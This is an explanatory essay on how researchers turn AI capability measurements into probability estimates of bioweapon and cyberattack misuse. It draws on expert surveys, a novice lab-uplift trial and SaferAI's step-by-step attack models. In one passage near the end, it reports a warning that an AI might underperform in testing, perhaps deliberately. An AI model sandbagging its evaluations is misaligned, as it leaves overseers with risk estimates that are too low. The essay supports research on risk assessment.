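A misuse risk model estimates how likely people are to cause harm with an AI that has a given measurable capability, which a capability threshold alone does not do. Researchers published two detailed attempts in 2025, one on epidemics and one on cyberattacks. Both based their probabilities mostly on judgment because no base rate exists for what happens once AI reaches a given level.

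### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then revised their estimates for thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities and for various safeguards.

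One of the capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The last column uses 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the minimum in the definition.

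| Condition | Median expert's chance for 2028 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards remove about nine tenths of the increase in the influenza scenario, but they are demanding. AI companies would have to keep their best models' weights private and protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies would have to make suppliers of synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% applies only to the influenza scenario, so it doesn't show how much the same safeguards would lower the 1.5%.

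Most survey participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their specialties.

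In a conditional forecast, a mistake about when AI will reach a level becomes a mistake about the risk. Suppose a participant gave a chance *q* that AI would match the virologists by early 2026, and a chance *r* of an epidemic if it didn't. To be consistent, the overall forecast has to satisfy

$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1-q) \times r.$$

If *q* was 5%, *r* was about 0.24%. Once o3 passed the test, that participant should have raised the overall forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%.

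A later survey found no such jump. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median risk estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The group was not the same as the 68 people surveyed earlier, and some may have decided that the test mattered less than they had thought. Either way, it would be a mistake to multiply the risk by five just because a model passed the test.

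The 1.5% also doesn't measure how much harm such a model would add. People who expected the result after 2030 would take its arrival by early 2026 as evidence that AI in general is progressing faster than they thought. They would then expect the models of 2028 to be more capable too, and the higher forecast presumably reflects that expectation.

### A trial that tested the forecasters

Nobody can check the epidemic forecasts yet, but the 77 people also predicted the result of a randomised trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three core tasks related to making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

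| | Succeed with internet only | Succeed with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The groups were about equal in size, so these results amount to roughly five successes with the internet alone and four with language models. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But if the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the language model group would have succeeded, so that forecast was clearly too high.

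The experts in the first study underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test, while the forecasters here overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. A model that can outscore virologists on questions about experiments may still be of little use to someone who has never done one. The trial doesn't settle what novices can do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what people would forecast if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with language models and 5% without. The median in that case was 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success raised the forecast to a little over twice the original 0.3%.

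The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before seeing the results, not far from the full group's 0.3%. Accuracy about the trial apparently had little bearing on people's estimates of outbreak risk, which also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic and what stops them.

### From benchmark scores to cyberattacks

SaferAI and its co-authors divide an attack into steps and ask how an AI of a given ability would change each one. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on a single step, in which a criminal group creates malware. They used Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles that lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

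The researchers told experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then showed the experts five puzzles, ranging from a seven-minute one to one of five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked how often the group would succeed if that puzzle were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. The experts' answers implied success rates of 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

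Only seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question. The other five had worked in two separate discussion groups. The table shows their average answers for a puzzle that took the fastest team about four hours.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (three experts) | 52% | 58% |
| Group B (two experts) | 34% | 33% |

After discussion, the estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups widened from 18 points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI this good would help them a lot. Group B thought that solving isolated puzzles is little evidence that an AI can help with real malware, where many problems have to be solved together. Five people are too few to measure how common each view is, but agreement within a panel is weak evidence that the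 panel is right.

#### Nine scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In each one, the expected yearly loss is

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

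The researchers first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, mostly from historical data. Experts then gave new values for AIs that could solve progressively harder tasks from two benchmarks. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

A computer simulation combined the answers into a range of possible losses. It repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values.

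Collecting such estimates from experts is slow. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instead used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

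With the AI of late 2025, the expected loss rose in seven scenarios and fell in two. Part of that fall was probably an artefact of the method. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a curve whose average is

$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}.$$

Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 10 and the range is 5 to 100, which gives an average of about 24. If an estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 8–14, the average falls to about 10, and the expected loss falls by more than half. The language model often narrowed lopsided ranges like this. It also wrote that current AI tools might hinder expert attackers, which accounts for some of the decrease.

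In the one scenario that both people and the language model estimated, their figures for the chance of success at each step were close. But the model's figures for quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human estimates sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues therefore suspect that the totals for the other eight scenarios are too low.

### A three-step example

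An invented attack with three steps shows how the multiplication works. Attackers complete the first step 40% of the time. Of those who do, 25% complete the second, and half of those complete the third. The chance of overall success is

$$0.40 \times 0.25 \times 0.50 = 5\%.$$

If AI doubles the chance of success at any one step, the total doubles to 10%. Adding ten percentage points instead raises the total most at the hardest step, the second, where it brings the total to 7%, compared with 6.25% at the first and 6% at the third. Modellers can use these comparisons to find the steps where better defences, or better tests of AI, would be most valuable.

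Disagreement about one step also carries over to the total. If the second step is malware creation and AI raises its probability from 25% to Group B's estimate of 33%, the total is 6.6%. With Group A's estimate of 58%, it is 11.6%. Group B would conclude that AI had increased the risk by about a third, and Group A that AI had more than doubled it.

#### When the steps depend on each other

The calculation above is correct because each percentage covers only the attackers who completed the previous step. Multiplying each step's success rate among all attackers would give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three steps 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time.

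| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51.2% |
| Unskilled attackers | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Average of all attackers, treated as independent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Attackers who completed the previous step | 50% | 68% | 76% | 26% |

Treating the steps as independent gives less than half the true figure, because most attackers who pass the first step are skilled and will probably pass the others.

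Treating the steps of an attack as independent can also exaggerate how much risk AI adds. In a three-step attack, for example, half the attackers might be skilled, with an 80% chance of success at each step, and half unskilled, with a 20% chance. If AI raises the unskilled attackers' chance to 50% at every step and doesn't help the skilled ones, the overall chance of success rises from 26% to 32%, an increase of less than a quarter. The average chance at each step rises from 50% to 65%, so a calculation that assumes independence shows the overall chance more than doubling, from 12.5% to 27.5%.

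Steps can also depend on each other in the opposite way. If completing the first step alerts the defenders, later steps become harder, and a calculation that assumes the steps are independent overstates the risk.

SaferAI's researchers ask for the chance of each step given success at the previous one, which avoids the basic mistake of treating the steps as independent. An expert who forgets that the attackers who got that far are better than average will still answer 50% instead of 68%. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time also helps, because averaging the experts at each step first can understate the overall chance of success. If one expert gives 20% for each of three steps and another gives 60%, their totals are 0.8% and 21.6%, which average 11.2%. Averaging at each step first would give 6.4%.

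Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) leave other links out of their calculation in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They note that easier attacks would probably attract more attackers, but they don't model this. They also warn that an AI that underperforms in testing, perhaps deliberately, would make every scenario look too safe at once.

### Disagreement, missing outcomes and false precision

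The experts disagreed enough to change a decision. In the survey of 77 people, the median first-round outbreak forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that can't be seen from the median alone. The range became much narrower in the second round, after people had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. As in the two malware groups, the narrowing may be partly due to learning and partly to conformity.

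Separate estimates of similar events sometimes agree fairly well. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that an AI that lets many more people with scientific training make dangerous viruses would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, with a lot of uncertainty. But Luca Righetti, who wrote the report, also worked on the 2025 survey, so the two results aren't fully independent.

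Other estimates are much higher. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, or at least about 2% a year in each of the 18. Different definitions of catastrophe may explain much of the difference, since the panel's examples included a loss of $100 billion, a tenth of the financial damage in the outbreak survey.

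Experts also disagree about which evidence counts. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that making such weapons takes hands-on skill that AI can't teach. However, the novices in the trial did seem to lack something that language models couldn't supply, at least in mid-2025.

Human-caused epidemics on this scale are too rare for outcomes to resolve the disagreement soon, so the modellers propose testing the parts of a model that produce results sooner. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before trials of how much AI helps people, much as the 77 forecasters did. They also expect some of the predicted increases in cyberattacks to be large enough for security companies to notice, although AI and attacks are both changing so fast that it would be hard to show that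 AI caused the increases.

In a smaller check on their reviewers, they falsified three of twelve probabilities in a scenario before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is reassuring about obvious errors, but one expert and three false numbers are weak evidence about whether reviewers would notice an estimate that was wrong by, say, ten points.

The modellers largely accept the objection that their figures are falsely precise. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions and recommend them for comparing risks and setting priorities. The figures may be unreliable even for these uses in the eight scenarios that rely on a language model, because a narrowed range can change how those scenarios rank.

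Their better argument is that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, the modellers know they have something to fix, whereas a "significant" increase could mean almost anything. For example, nobody could have traced the two suspicious decreases to the width of the estimator's ranges if the ratings had only been verbal.

### Use by regulators and companies in 2026

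The clearest official use of this approach is in Europe. In February 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced a three-year contract with the European Commission's AI Office on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The consortium will produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, and use them to guide tests of AI models. It includes SaferAI and GovAI, so some of the people who produced the 2025 estimates are now helping a regulator apply the approach. The contract doesn't commit the AI Office to a maximum acceptable probability.

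AI companies have moved less far toward attaching probabilities to misuse risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report set out a formal model for misaligned AI but a less formal one for chemical and biological weapons. Even with the formal model, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk in words.

Companies consult experts about weapons risks, but sometimes very few. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, says that some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A panel that small would struggle to produce a reliable probability, but its judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the same few opinions.
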